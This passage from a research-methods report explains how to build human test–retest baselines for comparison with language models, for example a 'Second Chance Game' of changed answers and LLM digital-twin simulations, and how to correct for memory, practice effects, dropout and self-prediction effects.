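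Before comparing a pair, examiners decided whether the print of unknown origin was good enough to identify someone. Some had judged the same print twice during the initial test, typically a week apart, and repeated 92.2% of those decisions. After seven months the figure was 89.7%. If the consistency after a week had come mainly from remembering answers, it should have fallen much further by seven months, so most of it probably came from judging the same evidence in the same way. This is encouraging for retests after shorter gaps, although a smudged print is harder to remember than a question about a famous person.

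Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, studied how much a person's second guess repeats the first. They asked 428 people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later, and checked whether the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than one guess.

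The improvement from averaging a person's two guesses shows how independent the guesses are, because averaging helps only if their errors differ. If the guesses are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging reduces the mean squared error by a fraction (1 − ρ) ÷ 2. A correlation of 1 gives no improvement, 0.9 gives 5% and 0.7 gives 15%. Vul and Pashler found that an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

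Waiting three weeks therefore made second guesses considerably more independent. They were still worth only a third of a second opinion from another person, but that shortfall doesn't measure memory, since someone who had forgotten the first session entirely would still have the same mistaken beliefs about airports. The study also can't provide a human score for the Second Chance Game, because almost any number from 0 to 100 differs from the first guess, so participants could give a different answer, as instructed, without anticipating anything.

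A gap can also be too long. The participant may learn some of the answers or change her mind for other reasons, and the changes in her answers in the neutral condition would then include real learning as well as drift. Three weeks is a sensible starting point for text questions because it lies between the two medical recommendations and matches Vul and Pashler's delay. The pilot should check whether people recognise the questions. If they recognise many of them, the researcher can lengthen the gap before the full study.

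### How many questions, and which ones

More questions make the estimate more precise but tire participants. At 45 seconds each, the 447 GPQA questions that Ackerman gave to models would take a person more than five and a half hours. Eighty questions would take an hour and allow 40 for each condition.

With 40 questions per condition, the participant who scored 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.95. That interval includes the random guesser's 0.69, so eighty questions are too few to show that one person can anticipate her answers. Across 60 participants with the same standard error, this error shrinks to about 0.01 in the group average, and differences between people become the main uncertainty. Ten questions per condition would double each person's standard error, which is tolerable in a large group but makes individual scores almost useless.

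Retesting only the questions that a participant got wrong would make the message "your answer was incorrect" true, but it would be a mistake because participants may change most of these answers anyway. In their fingerprint study, Ulery and colleagues deliberately retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly decided that two matching prints came from different fingers. Examiners repeated only 68 of these decisions (30.1%), although nobody told them that they had been wrong. If participants in the Second Chance Game behaved like this, they would change 70% of their answers in the neutral condition, and the instruction could add at most 30 percentage points.

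People often make errors on items they could easily have answered either way, so a set of past errors contains an unusually large number of unstable answers. Answers to difficult items are also less stable. Fingerprint examiners repeated 92% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger when they had rated the comparison easy or medium, but 69% when they had rated it difficult. A researcher should therefore retest all the questions, or a random sample of them, and aim for moderate difficulty. If the score will be compared with a model's, the model should answer the same questions.

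### What to tell participants before session one

Participants need to know that there are two sessions, but they should not learn in the first that the questions will be repeated. Those who expect a repeat may write down or try to memorise their answers, or look up the questions they found hard. The consent form can truthfully describe two sessions of multiple-choice questions three weeks apart, with a full explanation at the end. The experimenter should also withhold the correct answers until after the second session, because a participant who learns that the answer was C will choose C the next time regardless of the instruction.

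The fingerprint examiners did not know about the repeats even at the retest. This suits a study of consistency, and a researcher could run the neutral condition the same way. Participants in the instructed condition have to know about the first session, because "give a different answer" makes sense only to someone who knows she has answered before. If only one condition mentions the first session, the two differ in more than the instruction, so it is better to begin both with the same sentence, such as "You answered this question three weeks ago."

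### Whether to ask for second choices

A test-taker can avoid her old answer by picking an absurd option. Ackerman's check for this strategy requires knowing her second choice, which the experimenter can ask human participants for in session one. A participant who works out her old answer and avoids it should move to her recorded second choice much more often than the one third expected from a random pick.

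The problem with asking for a second choice is that it makes people think about the options for longer, and "B, or else C" is probably easier to remember than "B" alone. *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences* suggests that this advantage would last. In its first experiment, people who heard tone sequences more often recognised more of them immediately, and their advantage stayed the same size at each later test. A longer gap would then weaken everyone's memory without removing the difference. It is uncertain how far this applies to trivia questions, since considering an answer for longer isn't the same as hearing a tone sequence again.

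The schedule above deals with this by asking for second choices on a random 40 of the 80 questions. The software splits each set of 40 evenly between the neutral and instructed conditions, giving four groups of 20. The researcher runs the strategy check on the questions with second choices and compares their normalised lift with that of the other questions. If the lift is 0.81 with second choices and 0.79 without, asking for them did little harm. If it is 0.90 with and 0.70 without, asking has probably strengthened memory, and the researcher should report the score from the questions without second choices.

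Asking for second choices at the end of session two would avoid the memory problem but create a worse one. A participant may name the new answer she has just given as her second choice because it is fresh in her mind.

### Paying for a different answer

With people, the experimenter can offer a reward for changing the answer instead of falsely saying that the first answer was incorrect. For example, the message could be: "You answered this question three weeks ago. You will earn 10 cents if today's answer is different from that one." The neutral version might be: "You answered this question three weeks ago. You will earn 10 cents if today's answer is correct." The experimenter should also pay for correct answers in the first session, so that those answers are sincere.

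Paying people for any different answer removes the deception but changes the incentive. A model told that its answer was wrong has a reason to look for the best remaining option, whereas a person paid for a different answer has a reason to choose the option she is least likely to have chosen before. She can do this without knowing which answer was hers. If her chances of having chosen the four options were 40, 30, 20 and 10%, her second favourite would differ from her old answer 70% of the time, while the least plausible option would differ 90% of the time.

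The experimenter can reduce this by adding a sentence to the instructed version: "Choose the best answer other than the one you gave." Some participants will ignore it because the payment still favours the absurd option, and the second-choice check shows how many do. Paying a flat fee for the whole session would remove the temptation, but it would also give participants less reason to try.

The prompt's wording also affects how often test-takers change their answers. When Ackerman gave some models a milder prompt, with "Choose again" instead of "Choose a different answer", they changed fewer answers overall, although the pattern across models was similar. The wording should therefore be final before the main study begins, and a matched model run should use the same wording.

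### The recognition check

Asking participants how many questions they recognise isn't enough, because people often think they have seen things that are new to them. The new questions measure how often this happens. For example, participants might say "seen before" to 60% of the old questions (hits) and 45% of the new ones (false alarms).

Let r be the share of old questions that participants really recognise. Assume that they always say "seen before" to those, and that they treat the rest like new questions and say "seen before" to 45% of them. Then:

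hits = r + (1 − r) × false alarms

0.60 = r + (1 − r) × 0.45

Solving for r gives:

r = (hits − false alarms) ÷ (1 − false alarms) = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.27

By this estimate, participants recognised about 27% of the old questions, rather than the 60% they claimed. The formula has the same form as normalised lift.

The new questions must come from the same pool as the old ones, and software should decide at random which are new for each participant. If the new questions were noticeably harder or on different subjects, participants could identify them as new for that reason, and the formula would overstate recognition. The estimate is also imprecise for one person. With 80 old and 40 new questions, an estimate of 27% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for an average over 60 people.

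The formula treats recognition as all or nothing, but a question may feel only slightly familiar, and then the result depends on how readily participants say yes. Suppose people had the same memory as in the example but were much more cautious, with 10% false alarms. Under a standard model in which familiarity varies smoothly, they would have only about 18% hits, and the formula would give 9% instead of 27%. The hit and false-alarm rates are therefore worth reporting along with the estimate. In the tone study, hits fell with delay while false alarms did not change. This pattern indicates that people were forgetting the tunes, because a growing reluctance to say yes would have lowered both rates.

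More importantly, recognising a question is different from remembering the answer. A participant may know that she has seen the question about airports but have no idea what she chose, which does no harm in a game where she is told in both conditions that she has seen it. The check is best at detecting a gap that is clearly too short. If recognition is near zero, she is unlikely to remember many answers consciously, but if it is 27%, she could remember anywhere from almost none to about 27% of them. Researchers can narrow this range in the debrief by asking her, for a sample of questions, whether she recalled her first answer or inferred it. Memory that she can't report may still affect her score.

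The check has a drawback of its own, because it shows her all the old questions again just before the game. Hiding the answer options gives her less reason to work out the answers. A more cautious design would add 20 questions to session one and use them only for the check. She would then not see the game questions again before the game, but the researcher could no longer compare scores on recognised and unrecognised questions.

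### Retests as a yardstick for simulated people

Researchers who use language models to imitate particular people also rely on delayed retests. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, took a personality test, played economic games and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers put each person's interview transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

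On the General Social Survey, a participant's simulation matched their first answer 68.85% of the time, while participants matched their own first answers 81.25% of the time when they took the survey again. The usually quoted result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants, is the ratio of these two rates (0.85), not the share of answers predicted correctly. Simulations that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a ratio of 0.71. Random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers.

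The ratio allows for answers that a person changes over two weeks, which no one can be expected to predict. But it can exceed 1. Suppose a woman answers yes to a survey question 80% of the time and no 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. Her two answers agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. A model that always predicts yes matches her 80% of the time, so its ratio is 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. The ratio is above 1 only because the model's prediction doesn't vary randomly as her second answer does, so it isn't evidence of insight into her beyond her own.

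Memory would distort the ratio in the other direction. If participants remembered some of their answers after two weeks, their opinions would look more consistent than they are. With a true consistency of 75%, for example, the same 68.85% accuracy would give a ratio of 0.92. Waiting longer would reduce this problem but allow more real changes of opinion. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues compare participants' two-week consistency on 131 of the questions with earlier reliability estimates from surveys two years apart. The two-week figure was higher on 108 of them. The researchers expected this, since opinions change less in two weeks than in two years, but better memory at two weeks would produce the same pattern.

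The revision replaces the original model with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. In an analysis of 200 participants, simulations given both a person's interview and her other survey answers matched her answers 73% of the time, while participants matched their own answers 80% of the time. The simulations did less well on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between sessions, while the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29, no better than predicting the sample average for everyone (0.28). Without the retest, it would be unclear whether 0.28 was close to the lowest achievable error.

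The study also has two practical lessons for a retest of the Second Chance Game. Its website listed the retake as a later step, so participants could have known that the questions would return. That is reasonable for a survey of attitudes but risky for a game that depends on forgetting. Of the people the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first wave, only 72% finished the second, despite an extra $30. At that rate, a researcher who wants 60 people to finish both waves needs 84 to finish the first, and those who return may differ from those who don't.

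*Twin-2K-500 (2025)* later used retests in the same way. It introduced a public dataset for building "digital twins", which are model simulations of particular people. Participants answered over 500 questions and then repeated 17 tasks in a later wave, with an average test–retest accuracy of 81.72%. This figure measures something different from the 81.25% on the General Social Survey, which counts exact matches. For numerical questions, *Twin-2K-500* gives partial credit by putting both answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the difference between them from 1, so a person who moves from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 90% on that question.

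*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics (2026)* used 68 multiple-choice questions from the same dataset. People's earlier answers had an average agreement of 0.817 with their later ones, and twins running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, had 0.757. The ratio is 0.93, but this doesn't show that these twins beat the 0.85 of the interview-based simulations, because partial credit raises both agreement figures and the questions are different. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins (2026)* also used the retest wave and added correlations to the accuracy scores. One kind shows whether twins reproduce the differences between people on a task, and another shows whether a twin reproduces one person's pattern of answers across many items. Average agreement can hide a failure at either, because twins that always give the most common answer will often be right.

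*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations (2026)* still quotes the 85% figure and correctly describes it as a share of participants' own test–retest consistency.

These retests suggest roughly what change rate to expect in the neutral condition of the Second Chance Game. Participants changed about 19% of their answers to the General Social Survey in two weeks without being told to, and fingerprint examiners changed about 10% of their conclusions in seven months. The rate also varies widely between questions. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, the twins tended to do worse on questions where people agreed less with their earlier answers, with a correlation of 0.62. A model's poor score on a question may therefore partly reflect inconsistency in people's own answers, which is a good reason to publish the neutral change rate for each question as well as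 the average.

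## Errors that remain after the delay

After three weeks, participants have forgotten most of their answers, but some memory of the questions and answers remains. The delay also causes problems, because people learn things, change their minds or fail to come back.

The direction of each error depends on the task. In a change task such as the Second Chance Game, participants try to give a different answer, and the score is the normalised lift. In a consistency task, they answer again as well as they can, and the score is how often they give the same answer. In a self-prediction task, they predict their answer and later actually answer, and the score is how often the two match. "Up" in the table means the error makes the score too high.

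| Error | Change task | Consistency task | Self-prediction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answers (or predictions) | Up | Up | Up |
| Memory that participants can't report | Usually up | Up | Usually up |
| Practice effects | Slightly down | Down | Down |
| Answers looked up between sessions | Usually down | Down | Down |
| Changed opinions | Down | Down | Down |
| Dropout | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
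| Effect of a prediction on behaviour | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise | Up |

### Answers that participants remember

A participant who remembers an answer will avoid it when told to change and will usually repeat it in the neutral condition, as in the same-day retest. Both effects raise the normalised lift.

Let m be the share of answers she remembers, I the rate at which she would change her answers under instruction if she remembered none of them, and N the same rate in the neutral condition. If she always acts on her memory as described, and if the questions she remembers are otherwise typical, the researcher will observe:

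observed instructed rate = m + (1 − m) × I

observed neutral rate = (1 − m) × N

Suppose the true rates are 70% under instruction and 30% in the neutral condition, so the true normalised lift is 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or 0.57. If the participant remembers 20% of her answers, the instructed rate becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76%, and the neutral rate becomes 0.80 × 0.30 = 24%. The observed lift is then 0.52 ÷ 0.76, or 0.68. It would be 0.63 if she remembered 10% of her answers and 0.78 if she remembered 40%.

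A researcher who knows m can turn the formulas round and recover the true rates:

I = (observed instructed rate − m) ÷ (1 − m) = (0.76 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.70

N = observed neutral rate ÷ (1 − m) = 0.24 ÷ 0.80 = 0.30

Nobody knows m in practice, but the recognition check gives a rough upper limit. Setting m to the 27% from the earlier example gives a corrected lift of 0.51 for the same observed rates, while setting it to zero leaves the lift at 0.68. The researcher could report the range from 0.51 to 0.68, which is wide but less misleading than either figure alone.

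The same error affects consistency tasks. Someone who would repeat 75% of her answers without any memory will repeat 80% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75) if she remembers a fifth of them.

### When the correction makes the score worse

The correction works only if the remembered questions resemble the others, and they probably don't. Rettig, Höhne and Blom (2022), in *Memory Effects*, asked members of an online survey panel to recall answers they had given earlier in the same survey. People who had given extreme answers recalled them better than people who had given moderate ones. Recall was also best for questions about behaviour and worst for questions about beliefs. Quiz-takers are probably also better at remembering answers they were sure of, although an extreme answer isn't the same as a confident one.

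This matters because a participant can easily anticipate a confident answer even without memory. Suppose each condition has 100 questions, and she was sure of her answers to 20 of them. Without memory, she would change 19 of the 20 sure answers (95%) under instruction and 1 (5%) in the neutral condition. Of the other 80 answers, she would change 51 under instruction and 29 in the neutral condition. The overall rates are then 70% and 30%, as before, and the true lift is again 0.57.

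Now suppose she remembers her answers to the 20 sure questions and no others. Under instruction she changes all 20, plus 51 of the rest, for a rate of 71%. In the neutral condition she changes only 29. Her observed lift is 0.42 ÷ 0.71, or 0.59, so memory has barely affected it. Correcting with m at 20% changes the rates to 63.75% and 36.25% and lowers the lift to 0.43. The corrected lift is much further from the truth than the uncorrected lift because it covers only the 80 questions she was unsure about.

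If she instead remembers mainly the questions she struggled with, the correction will leave her score too high. A researcher could ask for a confidence rating with each first answer and apply the correction separately to confident and unconfident answers. This proposal is untested and needs an estimate of m for each group. Asking for ratings might also make the answers easier to remember.

### Why asking for the old answer doesn't isolate memory

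Asking participants "What did you answer last time?" fails as a way to estimate m because they can answer correctly without remembering. A participant may read the question again, notice that B seems right to her and conclude that she must have said B. This is the self-modelling that the Second Chance Game tests. Someone with no memory of the first session but a perfect ability to anticipate her own answers would get every question right.

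Survey researchers have tried to separate the two. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes earlier. Although 60% did so correctly, the researchers estimated that only 17% did so because of memory. The remaining 43% must have worked it out or guessed. (A task meant to interfere with memory made no difference, and nor did a somewhat longer interval within the survey, so filler tasks are a poor substitute for a delay of days or weeks.)

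Treating every correct reply as a memory gives absurd results, because the correction then removes the effect of self-modelling along with that of memory. Suppose the participant with observed rates of 76% and 24% correctly names 70% of her first answers. With m at 0.70, the correction gives a true instructed rate of 20% and a true neutral rate of 80%. She would be four times as likely to change an answer when nobody had told her to as when she was told to.

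A researcher could try to improve the estimate by asking participants whether they remember each answer, then asking them to name it even if they say they don't. In an invented example, participants say they remember half of their answers and name 80% of those correctly. They say they have forgotten the other half but still name 60% of those. If they would also have worked out 60% of the first half without remembering them, they really remembered (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 50% of the answers they claimed to remember, or 25% of all answers.

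The weak point is the assumption that both halves are equally easy to work out. People may well claim to remember the answers that come to mind most readily, and these are also the easiest to work out. If they could have worked out 75% of the first half, the estimate of real memories falls from 25% of all answers to 10%. The data can't show which figure is right.

### Looking for memory alone

Memory researchers often use remember/know judgements, in which people who recognise an item say whether they remember the moment they saw it or just know that they did. One proposal is to use these judgements in the Second Chance Game. After each answer in session two, the participant would pick one of three statements: "I remember what I chose last time", "I worked out what I would have chosen" or "I don't know what I chose". The researcher would then calculate the lift with and without the questions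 where she says she remembers her choice.

The judgements would probably identify some clear memories, such as having laughed at one of the options. But, as in the same-day retest, she may not always be able to tell a memory from an inference. Dropping the remembered questions also leaves a set that may be unusually hard to anticipate. In the example with 20 sure questions, the lift would be 0.59 with all the questions and 0.43 without the remembered ones. The true figure of 0.57 lies between them, so it makes sense to report both.

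Another proposal is to test memory for a detail that nobody could work out. In session one, software would show each question on a background of one of four colours, chosen at random. After the game in session two, the participant would see each question again and say which colour its background had been. She can't work out from a question about airports that its background was green, so any success above 25% must come from memory of the first session.

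If participants name the right colour for 31% of questions, the share they remember is (0.31 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 8%. With 80 questions, the standard error of that figure is about 7 percentage points for one person and about 1 point for a group of 60, so the test is useful only for groups.

A participant can easily remember her answer without the colour, so 8% is closer to a lower limit than an estimate. The recognition check gives a rough upper limit. With m at 8%, the observed rates of 76% and 24% give a lift of 0.65, so the two tests together narrow the range for the lift to between 0.51 and 0.65. This still assumes that the remembered questions are typical.

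A third proposal is to assign participants at random to a gap of three weeks or four months, which avoids asking them about memory. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) provide some support for the longer gap in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*. They asked members of an online panel about their answers from a previous wave. After four months or more, most people could not remember their answers, and Rettig and Struminskaya concluded that memory was then unlikely to cause much error.

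If memory inflates the lift at three weeks, the lift should be lower at four months. But opinions change more over four months, which also lowers the lift, so a fall from 0.68 to 0.58 wouldn't prove that memory was responsible. Similar lifts at both gaps would be more informative. They would suggest that neither fading memory nor changing opinions matters much, because both lower the lift and so can't cancel out. However, the study needs about twice as many participants.

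### Memory that participants can't report

People can be affected by an experience they don't recall. In priming, an earlier encounter with something makes it easier to recognise or produce later. In *Nonconscious Priming After 17 Years*, Mitchell (2006) mailed picture fragments to people who had seen some of the pictures in a laboratory seventeen years earlier, for one to three seconds each. They identified more fragments of the old pictures than of new ones, while people who had never been in the laboratory showed no such difference. The effect appeared even in participants who did not remember the original session.

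Traces of earlier exposure also remain after much shorter gaps. In *Very Long-Lasting Priming in Picture Naming*, people named pictures faster if they had seen them once, 6 to 48 weeks before. They also recognised the pictures more often than chance would predict, but performance on the two tests appeared unrelated. A near-zero result on a recognition check therefore can't rule out priming.

These findings are more worrying for picture benchmarks than for quizzes. *Replication and extension of long-term implicit memory* (2018) retested people 11 to 14 years after they had seen a set of words and pictures. The participants were still better at identifying fragments of the old items, which depends on how the items look. They no longer showed priming on tasks that depend on meaning, such as naming members of a category. Choosing an answer to a trivia question also depends mostly on meaning,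 but priming that has disappeared after 11 years may still be present after three weeks.

In the neutral condition, priming should draw a participant back to her old answer and lower her change rate. Under instruction, its effect depends on her strategy. If she assumes the first option that comes to mind is her old answer, priming gives her a stronger hint and she changes more often. If she looks for another attractive option, priming may lead her back to her old answer. The first strategy suits the game better, so priming will probably raise the lift overall.

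Relearning, which Ebbinghaus measured as savings, has a similar effect. A participant who spent a minute eliminating options in session one may repeat the same steps more quickly in session two and reach the same answer. One sign would be faster answers to old questions than to new ones of the same difficulty, although familiarity with the wording would also save time.

Another proposal is to measure this pull towards an earlier choice with a copying task. Session one could include 20 extra questions for which the participant only types out one of the four options, which software has picked at random. Three weeks later she answers these questions for the first time. If copying has no lasting effect, she should pick the copied option 25% of the time, however attractive the options are, because the software picked it at random. If participants pick it 29% of the time, copying has left a pull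 of 4 percentage points. Choosing an answer takes more thought than copying one, so the pull of a real first answer is probably larger.

### Practice effects

People tend to do better on an ability test the second time they take it. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined earlier studies of cognitive tests and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of first-time test-takers. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) found a similar gain of 0.28 standard deviations from the first test to the second, with further gains up to the fourth.

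People gain more from retaking a test when the questions are identical. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for identical tests and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternative versions. People gain almost as much on alternative versions that change only the surface of each question as they do on identical ones. Some studies find much larger gains. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people three times, and scores rose by about 10 IQ points, or two thirds of a standard deviation, with each retest. Memory tests showed the largest gains and creativity tests the smallest.

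The working-memory review describes three possible causes of a higher score on the second test. Taking the first test may have improved the ability itself. People may also be less anxious and more familiar with the format, which would make the second score a better measure of their ability than the first. Or they may have learned something specific to the test, such as a strategy or the answers to particular items. Only the last cause clearly makes the second score misleading.

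Accuracy doesn't count in the Second Chance Game, so practice affects the lift only by changing answers. If a participant gets 50% of the questions right in session one and 55% in session two, at least 5% of her answers have changed for reasons unrelated to the instruction. This slightly lowers both her lift and her consistency. Practice is a much bigger problem when the human baseline is an accuracy score averaged over several sessions with the same people.

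A longer gap is impractical because estimates of how long practice effects take to disappear range from about two to thirteen years. Practising beforehand is more promising. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018), a review of 122 studies, found no further gains after the third test. Two rounds of practice on unrelated questions might therefore produce most of the general gain before session one, although nobody seems to have tried this with the Second Chance Game.

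Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, tested another method, adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question to suit the test-taker's ability. Their 960 participants took four ability tests twice, about a month apart. The pattern of gains suggested that people had learned while taking the first test, and gains were substantially smaller when that test was adaptive. Adaptive testing would also give each participant in the Second Chance Game questions of moderate difficulty, but participants would then answer different sets of questions, which would make comparison with a model harder.

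### Looked-up answers and changed opinions

A participant may change her mind between sessions, for example after looking up the answer. In the neutral condition she gives her new answer, which counts as a change. Under instruction she avoids the option that now seems right, so she might choose her old answer.

Suppose this happens on 10% of questions, and she then picks at random from the three options other than her new favourite. She will return to her old answer a third of the time. On the other 90%, her change rates are still 70% and 30%.

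neutral rate = 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.37

instructed rate = 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.67 = 0.70

Her lift falls from 0.57 to 0.52. The neutral condition doesn't prevent this drop, because new knowledge adds changes in that condition and also makes the instruction harder to follow.

Looking things up can also have the opposite effect. Discovering that she was wrong about the capital of Australia may make someone remember that she used to believe it was Sydney. She can then easily avoid Sydney, which raises the lift as any other remembered answer does.

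To find out how much participants have learned, a researcher could have them answer some new questions from the same pool at the end of session two. This proposal needs no new equipment and only a few extra minutes. Suppose accuracy is 50% in session one and, in session two, 58% on old questions in the neutral condition and 53% on new ones. The 3-point gain on new questions reflects general practice. The other 5 points come from something specific to the old questions, which could be looking them up, thinking about them afterwards or discussing them with friends.

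The debrief can help separate these explanations, particularly if the experimenter tells participants that looking things up was not against the rules and won't affect payment. Dropping every question a participant admits to looking up is reasonable, but people are more likely to look up questions they were unsure about. The experimenter should therefore apply the same rule in both conditions and also report the result with all questions included.

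Opinion questions have no correct answers, so accuracy can't reveal a change. When people change their answers between two sessions, as they did in the General Social Survey study, nobody can tell how many of the changes are new opinions and how many come from people who were torn both times. A third session would help separate the two. If a person is equally torn each time, their first answers should agree with their third as often as with their second, but if their opinions are gradually shifting, the first answers should agree with the third less often. Fading memory of the first answers can also lower that agreement, so the method works best when all the gaps are long.

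A changed opinion should count as an error if the goal is to measure whether people can anticipate the answers they would give today. If the goal is instead to measure how well people understand their past selves, recognising that they used to think differently is part of the ability. A model that its developer has not updated has no earlier opinions of this kind, so the second goal has no close equivalent in the model's version of the test.

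### Participants who don't come back

Dropout shrinks the sample and may also change who is in it. People who return after three weeks may be more conscientious or have more free time, and people who found the first session confusing may be the least likely to return. It isn't obvious how these differences relate to self-modelling, so the direction of the error is unknown.

Suppose 84 people start and 60 finish, as in the earlier calculation, so the dropout rate is 29%. If the finishers' average lift is 0.60 and the other 24 people would have averaged 0.40, the average for all 84 would be 0.54. The researcher can't observe the missing scores but can calculate limits. If the missing people would have averaged somewhere between 0 and 1, the overall average lies between 0.43 and 0.71. These limits are wide, so it is worth spending money on reminders and a bonus for finishing.

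The researcher can also compare the first-session accuracy, answering times and ages of those who returned and those who didn't. Similar figures are reassuring but don't prove that the groups would have scored alike. If the groups differ in age, for instance, the researcher can give more weight to those who returned from the underrepresented age groups.

Participants do both conditions in session two, so anyone who misses that session is absent from both. Those who leave halfway through are a bigger problem because they have done the neutral half but not the instructed half. The simplest solution is to exclude them from both conditions and report how many there were.

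### Predictions that change the behaviour

A self-prediction can become accurate because the person made it. *The question-behaviour effect*, a review by Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), describes a 1980 demonstration by the psychologist Steven Sherman. He asked some people to predict whether they would do something socially desirable or undesirable, and asked others nothing. Of those who had made a prediction, 31% later did the desirable thing, compared with 4% of the others. The figures for undesirable behaviour were 40% and 68%.

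Predicting their own behaviour changes how people later act, which makes them look better at predicting themselves than they are. Suppose half of the predicting group had said they would do the desirable thing. Since 31% of the group later did it, the prediction would have been off by 19 percentage points. Among people who weren't asked to predict, 4% did it, and measured against that figure the prediction would have been off by 46 points, so making the prediction would have removed more than half of the error.

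Later studies found much smaller effects on average. Reviews usually express them in standard deviations:

| Review | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), health behaviours only | 0.09 |
| Wilding and colleagues (2016) | 0.14 |
| Wood and colleagues (2015) | 0.24 |
| Spangenberg and colleagues (2016) | 0.28 |

If half of people would do something anyway, effects of this size would raise that share to between about 54% and 61%. The lower estimates deserve more weight, because Wilding and colleagues found smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) cites a study that still found the effect 12 months after the questions were asked.

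Their own analysis covers 116 tests. Effects were larger for desirable behaviours, for easy ones and among students. Asking people to predict what they would do had more effect than asking what they intended to do. The reason is unclear. Making a prediction might bring people's attitudes to mind, make them uncomfortable about acting inconsistently or lead them to rehearse the behaviour mentally, but the analysis found little support for any of these explanations.

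Most of this research concerns behaviors such as voting, exercising and giving blood, which people have reasons to feel good or bad about, so it may not apply fully to predicting that one will choose B on a trivia question. Still, a participant who remembers predicting B could choose it to appear consistent, or because she sees no reason to think the question through again. A model that makes its prediction in one stateless session and answers in another can't remember the prediction, so neither effect can occur.

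Sherman addressed this with a comparison group that made no predictions. This works well for group-level questions, such as whether people overestimate how often they will volunteer, but it can miss the effect on quiz answers. If half the participants predict B and half predict C, and each moves towards their own prediction, the totals for B and C may not change even though everyone's predictions have become more accurate.

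One proposal for quizzes is to collect predictions and answers in both orders. Half the participants predict their answers first and take the quiz three weeks later. The other half take the quiz first and, three weeks later, say what they would choose if they had never seen the questions. The first group's predictions may influence their answers, and the second group may remember their answers. Both errors raise the score. If the groups are 78% and 72% accurate, 72% is the safer figure, although it could still be too high.

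## Disguising the repeat or testing people without memory

In a delayed retest, the long gap between sessions gives people time to learn, change their opinions or drop out. A researcher who finishes the test in one day avoids most of these problems, but then needs another way to keep the first answer from influencing the second.

### Repeating an item without saying so

In a disguised repeat, an item reappears without warning among many similar ones later in a long session. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, used this design with 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle.

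About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges look much less consistent than the fingerprint examiners, who repeated about 90% of their conclusions, partly because three scores are less likely to match than two. Suppose a judge gives a certain wine silver 70% of the time, bronze 15% and gold 15%. Any two of her scores will match 54% of the time, but all three will match only 35% of the time.

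Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about ones they liked. A researcher who repeated only disliked wines would therefore make the judges look more reliable than they are. Choosing the repeated items at random is safer.

In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen both disguised and delayed the repeated tasks. Seven experienced software professionals estimated how many hours they would need for programming tasks, making 60 estimates in three half-day sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared twice, always in different sessions. Grimstad and Jørgensen measured inconsistency as the higher estimate divided by the lower, minus one, so estimates of 10 and 15 hours differ by 50%.

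The average difference was 71% and the median was 50%. Only 7 of the 42 pairs of estimates were identical. One professional estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30. Adding up each person's six estimates before comparing them reduced the inconsistency from 50% to 36%, because some of the errors cancelled out. A human baseline for consistency should compare answers item by item, because totals hide some of the changes.

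Grimstad and Jørgensen assumed that nobody noticed the repeats and don't report checking. This matters little for their result, because a professional who remembered an earlier estimate would probably have repeated it, so the true inconsistency would be even larger than they measured. It would matter much more in a study that found people to be consistent.

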